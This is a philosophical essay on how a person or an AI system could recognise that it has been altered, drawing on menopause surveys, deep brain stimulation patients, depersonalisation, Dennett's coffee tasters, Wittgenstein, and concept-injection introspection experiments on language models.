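# How a system could know it has been altered without a stable self-model

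## The question and what an answer needs

People can often tell that something about them has changed. A man with a fever notices that he has read the same page three times, and a woman on a new medicine notices that she loses her temper over trifles. Engineers build machines that detect some of their own faults. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers interfered with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while they were running, and asked them whether anything had happened. In each case, the system would have to recognise an alteration in itself, meaning a change in how it works, such as failing eyesight, rather than a change in its input, such as a dark room. Researchers disagree about what this requires. One view is that it takes a self that persists through the change. Another is that the system needs only to have learned, from whatever source,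 a description of what it is normally like.

People often report an alteration by saying something like "I'm not quite myself today". This cannot be literally true, since nobody can fail to be herself. Locke took such phrases seriously in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay concerning Human Understanding*. English speakers say that a madman is "not himself" or "beside himself", and Locke thought that whoever first said so believed the person really had gone and left the man behind. Most speakers today mean only that they are working differently from usual, not that they have gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that asking whether someone has become a different person already assumes that she existed earlier and exists now. The change is in what sort of person she is.

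### Four requirements

Suppose that she is right, and right for a reason rather than by luck. She then needs at least four things:

1. a baseline, meaning a standard of how she normally functions;
2. a reading of her present state;
3. a comparison of the two;
4. an attribution, which is the step from noticing a difference to judging what caused it. Here the judgement has to be that the cause lies in a change in her.

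The baseline can be a written record instead of a memory, and it can come from another person. In *Women's experiences in the transition to menopause*, an interview study, a 51-year-old woman says her husband complains about her and tells her that her temperament has changed. He supplies part of the baseline. She accepts that there is a difference but cannot tell whether to attribute it to menstruation or to ageing. The reading of the current state can also come from outside, from a thermometer or the sound of one's own slurred speech. The comparison between baseline and reading is easy to overlook because in people it seems to happen by itself, but it can be missing even when both are available. A patient may have a diary of last month's moods and know how she feels this morning, yet never compare the two.

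Attribution causes the most trouble. Tania, a 52-year-old interviewed for *Menopause experiences among British South Asian women*, kept asking herself whether she was going through the menopause or just stressed by her divorce, since everything was happening at once. If the divorce was the cause, she may have been functioning as she always had, under more stress than usual. She would feel the same, and equally far from her baseline, in either case, but she would have changed only if the cause was the menopause.

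A survey suggests that many people can tell they feel different from usual but cannot explain why. Nina Coslov, who founded the organisation Women Living Better, and her colleagues asked more than 1,300 women aged 35 to 55, all in or near the menopausal transition, how often in the past three months they had not felt like themselves. According to Healio's *Brain fog, fatigue, mood swings* (2024), 63.3% answered half the time or more. The feeling tended to occur with anxiety, fatigue and pain, brain fog, sexual symptoms and volatile moods, which doctors have not usually associated with this stage of life. The researchers conjecture that women say they do not feel like themselves because they lack an explanatory model for what they feel. This fits Coslov's recollection of telling a friend on a walk that she did not feel like herself and did not know what was going on. The respondents were volunteers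 recruited by email and on social media, and each answered only once.

### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who senses a difference can base a weaker or stronger claim on it. "Something is unusual" means only that there is an anomaly, a state that is unusual for its context, whatever caused it. The cause may be outside the speaker, such as the weather. "I am working unusually" places the anomaly in the speaker. "I have been altered" adds that the speaker used to work differently and that something has since changed that.

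A system can work unusually without having been altered. A watch that has lost ten minutes a day since it left the factory works unusually for a watch, but nothing has altered it. To find the defect, its owner needs to know how watches of that make generally run. To establish an alteration, she needs to know how this particular watch ran before. A system can also be altered without working unusually, as when a repair leaves a watch running as watches should. Each of the three claims therefore implies the next weaker one only if the baseline is the system's own past. A system that knows itself mainly through descriptions of its kind may be able to say that it is working unusually, but not that it was ever different.

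### Recognising and reacting

A system can also respond to a change without recognising anything. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, gives the examples of a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees and a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" in front of red things. Both reliably distinguish between conditions in their surroundings, and in a sense so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. On the view that Brandom takes over from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, the thermostat and the parrot lack the relevant concepts. Having the concept red means being able to make the inferences that involve it, such as that what is scarlet is red and that what is red is not green. The parrot makes no such inferences, so its "That's red" is just a noise that red things cause it to make.

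On this view, a system recognises an alteration only if its report is connected to other things it can infer. It would have to treat "I have been altered" as incompatible with "I work exactly as I did yesterday", and as some reason to check its other judgements. A warning light on a dashboard does neither. Some philosophers require less, and hold that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because its function is to indicate it. But even on their account, the strip represents the temperature of the room and not a change in the thermostat itself.

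Immune cells may respond to alteration without anything that amounts to a judgement that the body has changed. They can seem a better candidate because immunologists describe them as telling self from nonself, but this "self" began as a convenient metaphor, which entered the theory after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self*. In the virologist Macfarlane Burnet's version, the immune system rejects whatever is foreign to the organism and leaves alone whatever originates in it. Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, defends a different theory, in which the speed of change matters and the origin does not. Molecular patterns that appear suddenly set off a destructive response even if the body produced them, while patterns that persist or appear gradually do not. A fast-growing tumour should therefore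 provoke an attack, while a slow-growing one should be tolerated. Pradeu allows that experiments may lead immunologists to revise or abandon the theory. If the theory is correct, immune cells respond to something quite close to alteration as such, relative to a level of activity that varies from tissue to tissue.

Language models can show the same gap. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tampered with models' answers while the models were still writing them. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model rates the words it reads, rose after the swap in all 19 models, but almost none of them reported any tampering. When a model did remark on the oddity, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. A swapped word changes the text the model is working on, so this was not an alteration in the sense defined above. Still, the models reacted to the disturbance every time,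 and when they offered a cause, it was almost always wrong.

### Records, self-descriptions, self-models and persisting identity

Four further terms are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about recognising alterations depends on which one an argument relies on.

A record is a stored trace of an earlier state, inside the system or outside it. Tree rings, for example, are a record of dry and wet years. A self-description is a set of stored claims about what a system is like, which may come from any source and may be out of date. A tree has no self-description, because its rings contain no such claims. A system can also have a self-description without a self-model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the usual design for such programs) because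 it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings.

A self-model is a representation of the system's own states that the system uses and updates as it works. For example, a factory robot might keep an estimate of the position of its joints and correct it with every movement. That estimate is a simple self-model. Suppose the robot breaks down, and technicians replace it with a new one of the same make and load the old robot's estimate into it. The self-model continues, but there is no persisting identity, because the new robot is a different system. Persisting identity means being one and the same subject or system at two times. It requires none of the other three. A pebble may persist for a million years without describing or modelling itself.

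A self-model is stable if its content stays the same across times and settings. Stability differs from persistence, since the same woman may think of herself as patient in March and hot-tempered in April.

### Two rival answers

According to the persistence answer, an alteration requires the same subject before and after. If whoever was in yesterday's state no longer exists, they have been replaced rather than altered. Similarly, a stranger who reads my diary and notices that his mood today differs from the mood I described hasn't discovered an alteration in anyone. So "I have been altered" is true only if the speaker is the one who was previously different, and to know it, she must presumably regard both states as hers. This fits well with Locke's definition of a person, which requires a being that can consider itself as "the same thinking thing, in different times and places".

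The self-description answer starts from the moment when the system recognises an alteration. Yesterday's state is over by then, so the system can compare it with today's only by using something it has now, whether a memory, a note, or a general belief about how it usually behaves. If what it has is accurate, and it can read its present state and relate the two, defenders of this answer see no further need for a lasting subject. They can add that persistence alone explains very little here, since pebbles persist without noticing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity separates the question of what makes a past being you from the question of what evidence shows that it was you. On the self-description answer, recognising an alteration is entirely a question of evidence.

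The two sides may be answering slightly different questions, one about what makes the claim true and the other about how a system could arrive at it. But they still reach different conclusions about systems, most obviously language models, that have a good description of themselves but whose claim to have existed before is doubtful.

### What a language model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

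What the function computes depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the predictions fit an enormous body of writing. After training, ordinary use of the model doesn't change the weights. Activations are temporary internal values that the model computes for each text it processes, and researchers can read some of them. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes patterns of activation that represent abstract concepts. Researchers can isolate such a pattern by comparing, for example, the model's activations on a text in capital letters with those on an ordinary text.

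After this first round of training, a model will continue any text plausibly, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, a later round that turns the text predictor into an assistant with a characteristic way of answering. Much of what the assistant tells users about itself, including its name and maker, typically comes from post-training and forms a self-description in the sense above.

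A model usually begins a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, because talking to a user does not change its weights and its activations are used only for the current text. Some products save notes about past conversations and insert them into the new one. These notes give the model a record, but it is stored outside the model, which reads it like any other text.

A language model can be altered in its weights or its activations, whereas a new question or instruction only gives it something else to work on. When Anthropic's researchers asked models about their internal states, they used concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations while it runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets a strict standard for success in such tests. The model's description of its state must be accurate, must causally depend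 on that state, and must not be inferred from reading its own earlier output. Recognising an alteration is broader than introspection, because a person who learns from her husband that she has become irritable would fail the last condition but might well meet all four of the requirements set out earlier.

### Detection rates and false positives

Suppose researchers alter a system in 100 trials, leave it unaltered in another 100, and ask each time whether anything has changed. The detection rate is the share of altered trials in which the system reports an alteration, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered trials in which it reports one. A system that says yes 90 times in each group has a detection rate of 90%, but its false positive rate is also 90%, so its answers don't indicate whether it was altered. A system that says yes in 20 of the altered trials and none of the unaltered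 ones misses most alterations, but a yes from it is evidence of one. Anthropic therefore subtracts false positives when it compares models. With the best injection method, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shows why this precaution is needed. Injection made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, more likely to answer yes to any question, and this bias accounted for all of its apparent success at detection. The model still did far better than chance at picking which of ten sentences had received the injection. A good control is a sham trial, in which the researchers ask the same question but alter nothing. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports over 78,000 measurements with such controls on eight models whose weights are public. Its score can be read as the chance that a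 model's report points more strongly to an alteration on a randomly chosen altered trial than on a randomly chosen sham trial. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007.

The survey of midlife women has no such control. Every respondent was in or near the menopausal transition, so the 63.3% is like a detection rate reported without a false positive rate, and 25-year-old women might have answered much the same way. The question also began with a statement that many women feel this way, which may have encouraged some respondents to agree.

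## What counts as being oneself or not

Anyone who claims not to be working normally needs a standard of normal functioning, and "normal" can mean at least four things. It can mean typical of the kind, as when a doctor compares a woman with other women of her age. It can mean working as designed, with each part doing what evolution selected it to do or an engineer built it to do. It can also mean what is usual for the individual, or what she endorses as her own. The same state can meet some of these standards and fail others, and people who say they are not themselves rarely specify which one they mean.

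### Typical of the kind, or working as designed

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to define normal functioning from biological facts alone. He compared each individual with a reference class of the same species, sex and age group, such as girls aged seven to nine. A part functions normally if its contribution to survival and reproduction is statistically typical of that class. A person is healthy if every part is ready to make this contribution when needed, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some ability below that level.

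A trait is not unhealthy just because it is rare. Red hair and a long-distance runner's heart are both unusual and healthy. Only a shortfall in function makes a trait unhealthy, and where the shortfall begins is partly a convention. The definition explains some medical judgments that would otherwise look arbitrary. People who cannot make insulin are ill, but people who cannot make vitamin C are not, because human bodies typically make insulin and don't make vitamin C. Boorse limited the argument to physical health and did not extend it to mental health.

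This standard alone is not enough to detect an alteration. Boorse mentions a man who cannot lift a heavy weight. He may be an ordinary man or a strong man weakened by Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone. Neither could lift the weight, but only the strong man has changed, and someone who measured only lifting would have to know what he could lift before to detect the change.

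The design standard depends on what a part is for. It usually agrees with the typical standard, since typical parts mostly do what evolution selected them to do. Wakefield (2014), who defends a different theory of disorder, agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires some part to be incapable of performing its biological function. The two standards give different results when a defect is universal. If polluted air irritated everyone's lungs, irritated lungs would be typical, but lungs did not evolve to be irritated. Boorse saw this problem and proposed counting any limitation that the environment causes as a disease. His account still does not cover a universal genetic disease, or decline that comes from within and is typical of old age. He called such cases anomalies that deserved more analysis. For manufactured things, the design standard seems clearly better. If every watch of a certain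 make loses ten minutes a day, each one is faulty even though it is typical of its make.

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot keep values out of his definition of health, because somebody has to decide that age and sex define a reference class and that diabetes, for example, does not. A diabetic functions typically when compared only with other diabetics.

### Usual for this individual

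The choice of reference class matters a lot for women in perimenopause, the years leading up to the last menstrual period. Boorse would compare a 48-year-old woman with other women of about her age. If volatile moods are typical at that age and have an internal cause, then on his account she has no disease. But she may be functioning very differently from how she did at 38.

Nina Coslov uses both standards. She told Healio that it helps most women to know that mood changes, poor sleep or just feeling "off" are normal at this stage, where "normal" means typical of the kind. "Not feeling like myself" is a judgment by the personal standard, and a woman can consistently say it while accepting that her symptoms are normal.

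In *“Not feeling like myself” in perimenopause*, Coslov, Richardson and Woods (2024) used the 2020 survey of midlife women described earlier to relate how often each woman had not felt like herself to 61 symptoms and how much they bothered her. After adjusting for education and overall stress, they found that five groups of symptoms, including anxiety, brain fog and pain, best predicted the feeling. Hot flushes were not among the five. This may be because anxiety and brain fog affect how a woman does almost everything else, whereas a flush is something odd that happens to her. Pain fits this explanation less well. Since the women reported both the symptoms and the feeling, a woman who was having a bad month may also have given gloomier answers to both questions.

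People may detect a change by the personal standard before it meets the medical one. By the usual criteria, the menopausal transition begins when consecutive cycles have twice differed in length by seven days or more. Coslov says that many women feel the effects of fluctuating hormones earlier, while their cycles are still regular, and that doctors often do not recognise what is happening. Her survey cannot show that hormones were the cause, and women are often unsure themselves. The Menopause Society's *Many Women Still Confused About Perimenopause* (2026) estimates that about a third of women are uncertain whether they are in perimenopause. According to Powers Health's *Why do so many women miss the signs of perimenopause* (2026), 56% of respondents struggled to tell whether perimenopause or something else caused the changes they noticed, and no laboratory test gives a definitive answer.

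The personal standard also leaves open how far back to look. One respondent to *An online survey of postmenopausal women to determine their attitudes and knowledge* wrote that she was "back to being myself" but regretted several lost years in which she was not. Her altered state must have become statistically usual for her by then, but she still took her earlier self as the baseline.

### Patients with a stimulator in the brain

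In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device sends current through them. Clinicians can adjust the settings or turn the current off. Everyone knows that the treatment has altered the patient, so we can ask how reliably feeling like oneself indicates being unaltered.

Feeling like oneself is a poor guide to whether one has been altered. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a condition that can fill nearly all of a patient's waking hours with unwanted thoughts and rituals. Six months to about seven and a half years after the operation, thirteen felt more themselves than before, four felt that they had not changed as people, and one felt less herself. The researchers deliberately left "changed as a person" undefined. Some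 patients said they had changed because they were at last who they really were, and others gave the same reason for saying they had not changed. An earlier paper from the same group, *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* (2013), quotes a patient who felt the effect as soon as the current came on and said, "now I am back again".

Whether these patients count as themselves by the personal standard depends on which period of their lives they are compared with. A man whom the researchers call Adrian developed the disorder at 13 and had lived with it for 45 to 50 years. Compared with those decades, his openness and spontaneity after the operation are a complete departure, and he himself speaks of Adrian-1 and Adrian-2. But he thinks he would have become this person without the illness, and he cites habits of his father's that he now notices in himself. His wife found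 that he was not the man she had married. By her baseline she was right, since she had married a man with compulsions. They tried other settings, but the compulsions returned at once. Nine of the 18 patients judged their changes by how they had been before the illness, which is difficult for anyone who fell ill as a child.

A patient can recognise a change as her own and still dislike it. Janet, another patient, began to speak her mind and lost friends over it. She could no longer concentrate on a magazine, and she cared less about other people. She disliked some of this but still felt that it was who she actually was. A different woman found her sudden sexual desire so foreign that it seemed to belong to someone standing next to her. After her therapist changed the settings, she said, "now it's me again". She was also the one patient who felt less herself overall, because she had become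 short-tempered. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that she had not been like that before.

One philosophical account of what makes a change one's own, derived from Harry Frankfurt, is that a desire belongs to a person if she endorses it on reflection. De Haan and colleagues object that this does not explain her basis for endorsing it. The endorsement also seems to need a further endorsement, and so on without end. Marya Schechtman proposes that a change belongs to a person if she can fit it into a coherent story of her life that is consistent with the observable facts. But too many stories can meet this test. "This is a side effect" and "this is who I actually am" may both fit the facts, yet only the first is a reason to change the stimulation settings. Any test that relies on the patient's own verdict may also be unreliable in practice, because stimulation can induce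 mania and so affect her judgement.

Patients with Parkinson's disease more often report feeling strange, and they generally want their movement back rather than a change in how they think and feel. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 19 of 29 such patients felt unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients in Australia for *I Miss Being Me* (2017) and found that eight had at times felt estranged from themselves, to varying degrees. For some, the estrangement came with a loss of control. One woman became manic and impulsive and attempted suicide, and her family told her they did not recognise her. She said she was who she was now, "But it's not the me that went into the surgery". Others felt restored but still strange. A 54-year-old woman who felt 15 years younger tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and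 spent two months in a wheelchair.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that patients who had felt alienated by their illness were more likely to feel estranged after surgery. The four patients who did not feel that Parkinson's intruded on their lives reported no estrangement. Of the other 13, eight reported estrangement and five gave answers too unclear to classify. If those five count as free of estrangement, chance alone would place all four untroubled patients in the group without estrangement about one time in 19, so the finding is suggestive at best. Patients in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) tended instead to feel more themselves, because they identified with the people they had been before the disease.

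Patients with the two conditions nevertheless describe similar changes in behaviour: they become more direct, more irritable and readier to say what they think. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this is a welcome correction for people whom anxiety has held back for decades, while in Parkinson's patients it more easily becomes a lack of restraint. If so, similar changes can make one person feel restored and another feel estranged because their starting points differed. Surgery also comes with changes in medication and often with therapy, and Gilbert and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute the changes to stimulation alone. The evidence is generally thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) counted 77 texts on the ethics of such treatments, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces,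 ten were interview studies and two contained quantitative data.

Single cases can still refute a general claim, and several patients failed to feel an alteration that had certainly happened. Adrian did not realise he was completely different until someone pointed it out, minutes after the current came on. One of the Parkinson's patients switched his stimulator off by accident and noticed only a few hours later, when he had trouble typing. Another patient did feel the change and correctly attributed it to her device. While clinicians were adjusting it, she set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", she said afterwards. She felt that something was wrong, and she could identify the cause because she knew that the device had been turned up that day, whereas drugs "creep up on you".

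### Feeling unreal

People can also feel profoundly strange when no device or drug has altered them. In depersonalisation, they feel detached from their bodies and often emotionally numb, and their surroundings may seem unreal. *Touching and being touched* quotes a typical description: "I look at this body and cannot understand why I am within it." People in this state can still tell how things feel from how they are. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* gives an estimate that 74% of people have a mild, passing episode at some point, often because of stress or tiredness. In depersonalisation disorder, the state persists and causes distress.

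*Losing Ourselves* summarises an explanation by Anil Seth and colleagues of presence, the sense that oneself and the world are really there. The explanation is based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat and breathing. It assumes that the brain, as it regulates the heart and other organs, continually predicts the bodily signals that should result. If the predictions are good enough to suppress the incoming signals, the person feels present. In depersonalisation, on this account, the predictions are too imprecise to suppress them, and the sense of presence weakens.

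Such a process involves a baseline, a reading and a comparison, but on a far smaller scale than a woman comparing this year with last. The baseline is what the brain expects of its body at that moment. A person could therefore feel strange without consulting any memory or description of herself, even when both are sound. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* similarly concludes that the brain fails to model its own emotional states while the person's narrative of who she is remains intact.

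The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self* (2024) found that people with more depersonalisation traits trusted their bodily signals less, but it found no significant link between these traits and how much people noticed the signals. This fits the idea that the signals arrive and the brain mishandles them, although the correlation was moderate and the participants were not patients. Sierra and David propose a competing model, in which the brain exerts too much control over emotion. Their model draws on findings that emotional stimuli produce less activity in patients' anterior insula, which other accounts connect with bodily feeling, and more in their lateral prefrontal cortex. *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson, 2022) proposes using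 virtual reality to bring on brief episodes in healthy people, which would let researchers observe the same person before and during an episode.

If the predictive account is right, depersonalisation involves an alteration in the brain's predictions rather than in the body that seems foreign. The feeling would indicate that something has changed but would be a poor guide to what had changed. A feeling of strangeness is some evidence that a person's present state does not match something she expected, such as a bodily signal or her usual temper, but the expectation may be at fault rather than the state. A fleeting episode is weak evidence of lasting alteration, since many people have one when they are tired. Feeling like oneself is no better evidence of being unaltered, since 13 of 18 patients felt more like themselves while their brains were being electrically stimulated.

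### The normal state of a language model

A language model would need a baseline to recognise that it had been altered. There are at least three candidates: the text predictor that results from the first round of training, the assistant that post-training makes out of it, and whatever role a prompt sets, such as a pirate or a tutor. Suppose a model answers a question with three more questions. That is normal for a text predictor, because lists of questions are common in writing, but it is usually a malfunction in an assistant. It would be correct for a role if the prompt asked for a tutor who never gives the answer away.

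The typical standard runs into Kingma's problem, because models that have had only the first round of training typically continue a text, while those the public uses typically answer it. The design standard is not much clearer, since developers train the same weights twice, for different purposes. It seems natural to judge a model by the later purpose, just as we would judge a shed converted into an office by how well it works as an office. On that reading, the assistant is the norm, and a model that lapses into merely continuing text is working badly.

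Applying the personal standard requires deciding what the individual is. If it is a particular set of weights, its usual behavior is how those weights behave across all their conversations, which for a commercial chatbot means mostly as an assistant. If it is a single conversation, a model that had played a pirate for fifty pages would become unlike itself by dropping the accent. Even then, dropping it on request would not be an alteration, because a prompt changes only the model's input. Post-training does alter the text predictor, but the assistant did not exist before post-training, so it has even less of an earlier self to return to than a patient who fell ill in childhood.

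Endorsement is the weakest of the four standards here. Since a model's self-description comes largely from post-training, developers who retrained a model to be curt could, in the same round, train it to call curtness its natural manner. Its self-description would then match its behaviour and show no trace of the change. De Haan and colleagues had a similar worry about patients whose judgement the stimulation might affect, but those patients could ask their sisters or former therapists whether they had changed.

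For experiments such as concept injection, the most useful baseline is a sham trial with the same model and the same prompt. This applies the personal standard with the input held constant, so no one can mistake a role the model is playing for an alteration. But only the researchers can compare the two trials, because the model has no access to the other trial, only to what its weights and the text in front of it provide.

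## Has the system changed, or its standard of comparison?

A baseline can change too. Adults who go back to their old school often find the desks much smaller than they remember, though the desks have not shrunk. One explanation is that people remember sizes relative to a standard that grows as they do, so they now remember a big desk as one that would be big for an adult. A tape measure can settle the matter for desks, but when a taste or mood seems different, it is much harder to tell whether the experience or the standard has changed.

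### Two coffee tasters

*Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) describes two Maxwell House coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to keep the coffee's flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they joined, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says that it tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his preferences haven't changed, but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his machinery for tasting.

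Either man may be wrong about what has changed. The coffee may have come to taste different to Chase so gradually that he didn't notice, while his standards stayed the same. He would then be in the state Sanborn claims to be in. Sanborn may be remembering the old coffee as better than it was, much as adults remember their childhood desks as bigger than they were. Or each man's taste and standards may both have changed a little.

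The coffee might also have changed. Sanborn's colleagues agree that it hasn't, and he notices no difference from one day to the next. But tasters who compare each day's cup with the previous day's would miss a slow change in the recipe, just as they would miss a slow change in their tongues. Dennett assumes that the coffee has stayed the same, and a chemist could check this. If it has, both men can know that they have been altered, because they now judge the same coffee differently. They still don't know which part of them has changed. This matters in practice, because a change in their sense of taste would be a reason to see a doctor, while a change in their standards would be a reason to buy better coffee.

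### One number and two unknowns

Suppose how much a man likes a coffee equals how good it tastes to him minus the standard he holds it to. The scale is invented, but it shows why the two men can't tell whether the taste or their standard has changed.

| | Taste | Standard | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years ago | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Now, if Chase's account is right | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Now, if Sanborn's account is right | 4 | 5 | −1 |
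| Now, if both have changed | 6 | 7 | −1 |

A taster's liking for a coffee has fallen by three points, from 2 to −1. His standard may have risen by three, the taste may have fallen by three, or the standard may have risen and the taste fallen by amounts that add up to three. If he knows only how much he likes the coffee, he has one equation with two unknowns. Taking another sip doesn't help, because he would score it −1 again.

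A second reference can help if the change did not affect it. Suppose Sanborn has reason to think that any damage is on the left side of his tongue, so he puts a drop of coffee on the right side. If his standard has risen to 8, he will dislike the coffee, since 7 − 8 = −1. If his standard is still 5 and the taste has fallen on the left, he will like it, since 7 − 5 = 2. The test depends on the right side being healthy. If the damage has spread to the whole tongue, he will get −1 on both sides and wrongly conclude that his standard has risen.

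A tin of the original coffee, even if it had stayed fresh, could only reveal a change in the coffee, so it would not help settle which man was right. Each man would taste the old and new coffee with the same tongue and judge them by the same standard, so he would score them the same in either case.

Something like the test with two halves of a tongue occurs in real patients. Dennett quotes a 1980 report by Damasio and colleagues on a man with brain damage who saw normal colours to the right of centre and only shades of grey to the left. As soon as part of a coloured object crossed into the right side, he could name its colour. He did not need to remember how colours used to look, because he could still see them on the right. But Dennett points out that nobody tested whether he could sort colours shown on the left, so his trouble might have been in naming colours rather than seeing them.

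### The surgeon's prank

Philosophers have long wondered whether two people who both call grass green might see different colours. Dennett argues that even a machine that fed one person's visual experience into another's brain would not settle the question. The receiver might report a yellow sky, then a blue one after a technician turned the plug round. To decide which way the plug should go, the technician would have to rely on the two people's reports, but the original question was whether people who give the same reports see the same colours.

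Several philosophers tried to avoid this difficulty by putting both experiences in one person. In their thought experiment, you wake up to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. Nobody else notices a change, so it must be in you. It seems natural to conclude that your experience of colour has been inverted, and perhaps doctors later discover how a malicious surgeon did it.

Dennett replies that the surgeon could have done it in two ways. He could have reversed the signals early on, for example in the optic nerve, or left them alone and reversed the links through which your brain compares today's colours with remembered ones. In the second case, your colour experience would be the same as ever, but you would react as if it had changed. By hypothesis, you would wake up equally shocked either way. Your memory connects you to your earlier experiences much as the cable connects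 the two people, and like them, you cannot tell which end of the connection is wrong.

In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. To notice that an experience has changed, a person has to compare the present one with an earlier one.
2. The earlier experience is over, so she has to use a memory or a standard that she has now.
3. Her verdict depends on how the present experience relates to that memory or standard.
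4. A change in the experience and a suitable change in the memory or standard can lead to the same verdict.
5. She has no other inner evidence of which one changed.
6. So she cannot tell by inner comparison alone whether it was the experience or the memory or standard that changed.

The second premise seems very hard to deny. It holds even for what philosophers call a "quasi-memory", an apparent memory that may come from someone else's life. The fourth premise is easier to question, because Dennett stipulates that the two operations feel the same. In practice, tampering with memory might make a patient slow or confused, which would give her a clue. But to recognize it, she would have to know what such tampering usually does to people, and she could hardly have learned that by introspection. The fifth premise is the most doubtful, since people remember many things and can compare those memories.

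Under this argument, the victim of the prank still knows that something has happened to her, because both operations alter her, and her friends can tell her that the grass has not changed. Dennett says Chase can also reliably report that drinking coffee now leads him to a different judgement, but he is only guessing when he says which part stayed the same.

Dennett draws a much stronger conclusion. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the ways things seem to us, such as the taste of coffee, and he argues that qualia as traditionally conceived do not exist. One of his reasons is that taste may not be separable from liking. Chase's wife tells him not to be silly, because adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker may similarly insist that beer no longer tastes to him as the first sip did, or he would have given it up. If they are right, there was never a taste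 of 7 separate from the standard used to judge it.

This is a reasonable objection to my arithmetic as an account of experience, but it is less of a problem for someone who wants to know whether he has been altered. Whatever we decide about tastes, Sanborn's taste buds either respond to coffee as they did six years ago or they don't. Dennett accepts this and suggests treating the two men's claims as hypotheses about whether the same liquids still produce the same responses in them.

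### When the person adapts

So far there has always been a mismatch to notice, but in another of Dennett's cases it disappears. A surgeon reconnects Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. At first Chase puts gravy on his ice cream. Over time he adapts, until no one testing what he says or does could distinguish him from other people or from himself before the operation.

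On the same invented scale, suppose the operation lowers the taste of coffee from 7 to 4 and his standard then drifts down from 5 to 2. His liking is 2 again, so he detects nothing wrong by inner comparison, even though both the taste and his standard have changed. A gradual change can also go unnoticed without any adaptation. If taste fell by three points evenly over six years, it would fall by little more than a thousandth of a point a day.

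Dennett gives two accounts of what happened to Chase. Things may still taste wrong to him, but his memories of how they used to taste have shifted to match. Or his brain may have corrected the signals before they produced a taste, so that sugar really tastes sweet to him again. Chase cannot tell which is true. According to Dennett, scientists who knew every detail of his nervous system could not tell either, because they would still have to decide at what stage of the process the taste occurs.

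Experiments with spectacles that turn the visual field upside down raise a similar question. Wearers adapt remarkably well within days, but it is unclear whether they have turned the picture the right way up or turned everything else in their minds upside down to fit it. Dennett doubts there has to be an answer. Someone who believes in qualia can reply that there may be facts nobody can find out. But neither side disputes that Chase had an operation or that the wearers put on spectacles. As with a repaired watch, a record of what was done is better evidence of the alteration than how well the system works now.

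### What makes a check independent

Consulting another memory may not help Chase confirm his memory of the old coffee. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the time only if there is some way to test whether the picture itself is correct. Wittgenstein compares checking without such a test to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

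A check is independent only with respect to a particular source of error. If a word in my newspaper is smudged, a second copy will show me what it was, but it won't correct a reporter's error, because every copy contains it. Similarly, the healthy half of Sanborn's tongue is independent of damage to the other half, but not of a change in his standard. Engineers who fit a machine with two sensors also have to consider whether a fault in something the sensors share, such as a power supply, could affect both.

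Wittgenstein raises a more radical problem in section 258. He imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words and has only concentrated on the sensation while writing the sign. When the sensation seems to return on a later day, he writes "S" again. He objects that he has no criterion for having got it right. Whatever seems right to him will count as right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'".

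The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* argues that nothing gave "S" a meaning in the first place, so there is no correct use of it to remember or forget. Many readers have instead taken the point to be that memory is unreliable. On the encyclopedia's reading, section 265 isn't about unreliable memory either, because the diarist may have nothing like the real timetable that a traveller could misremember.

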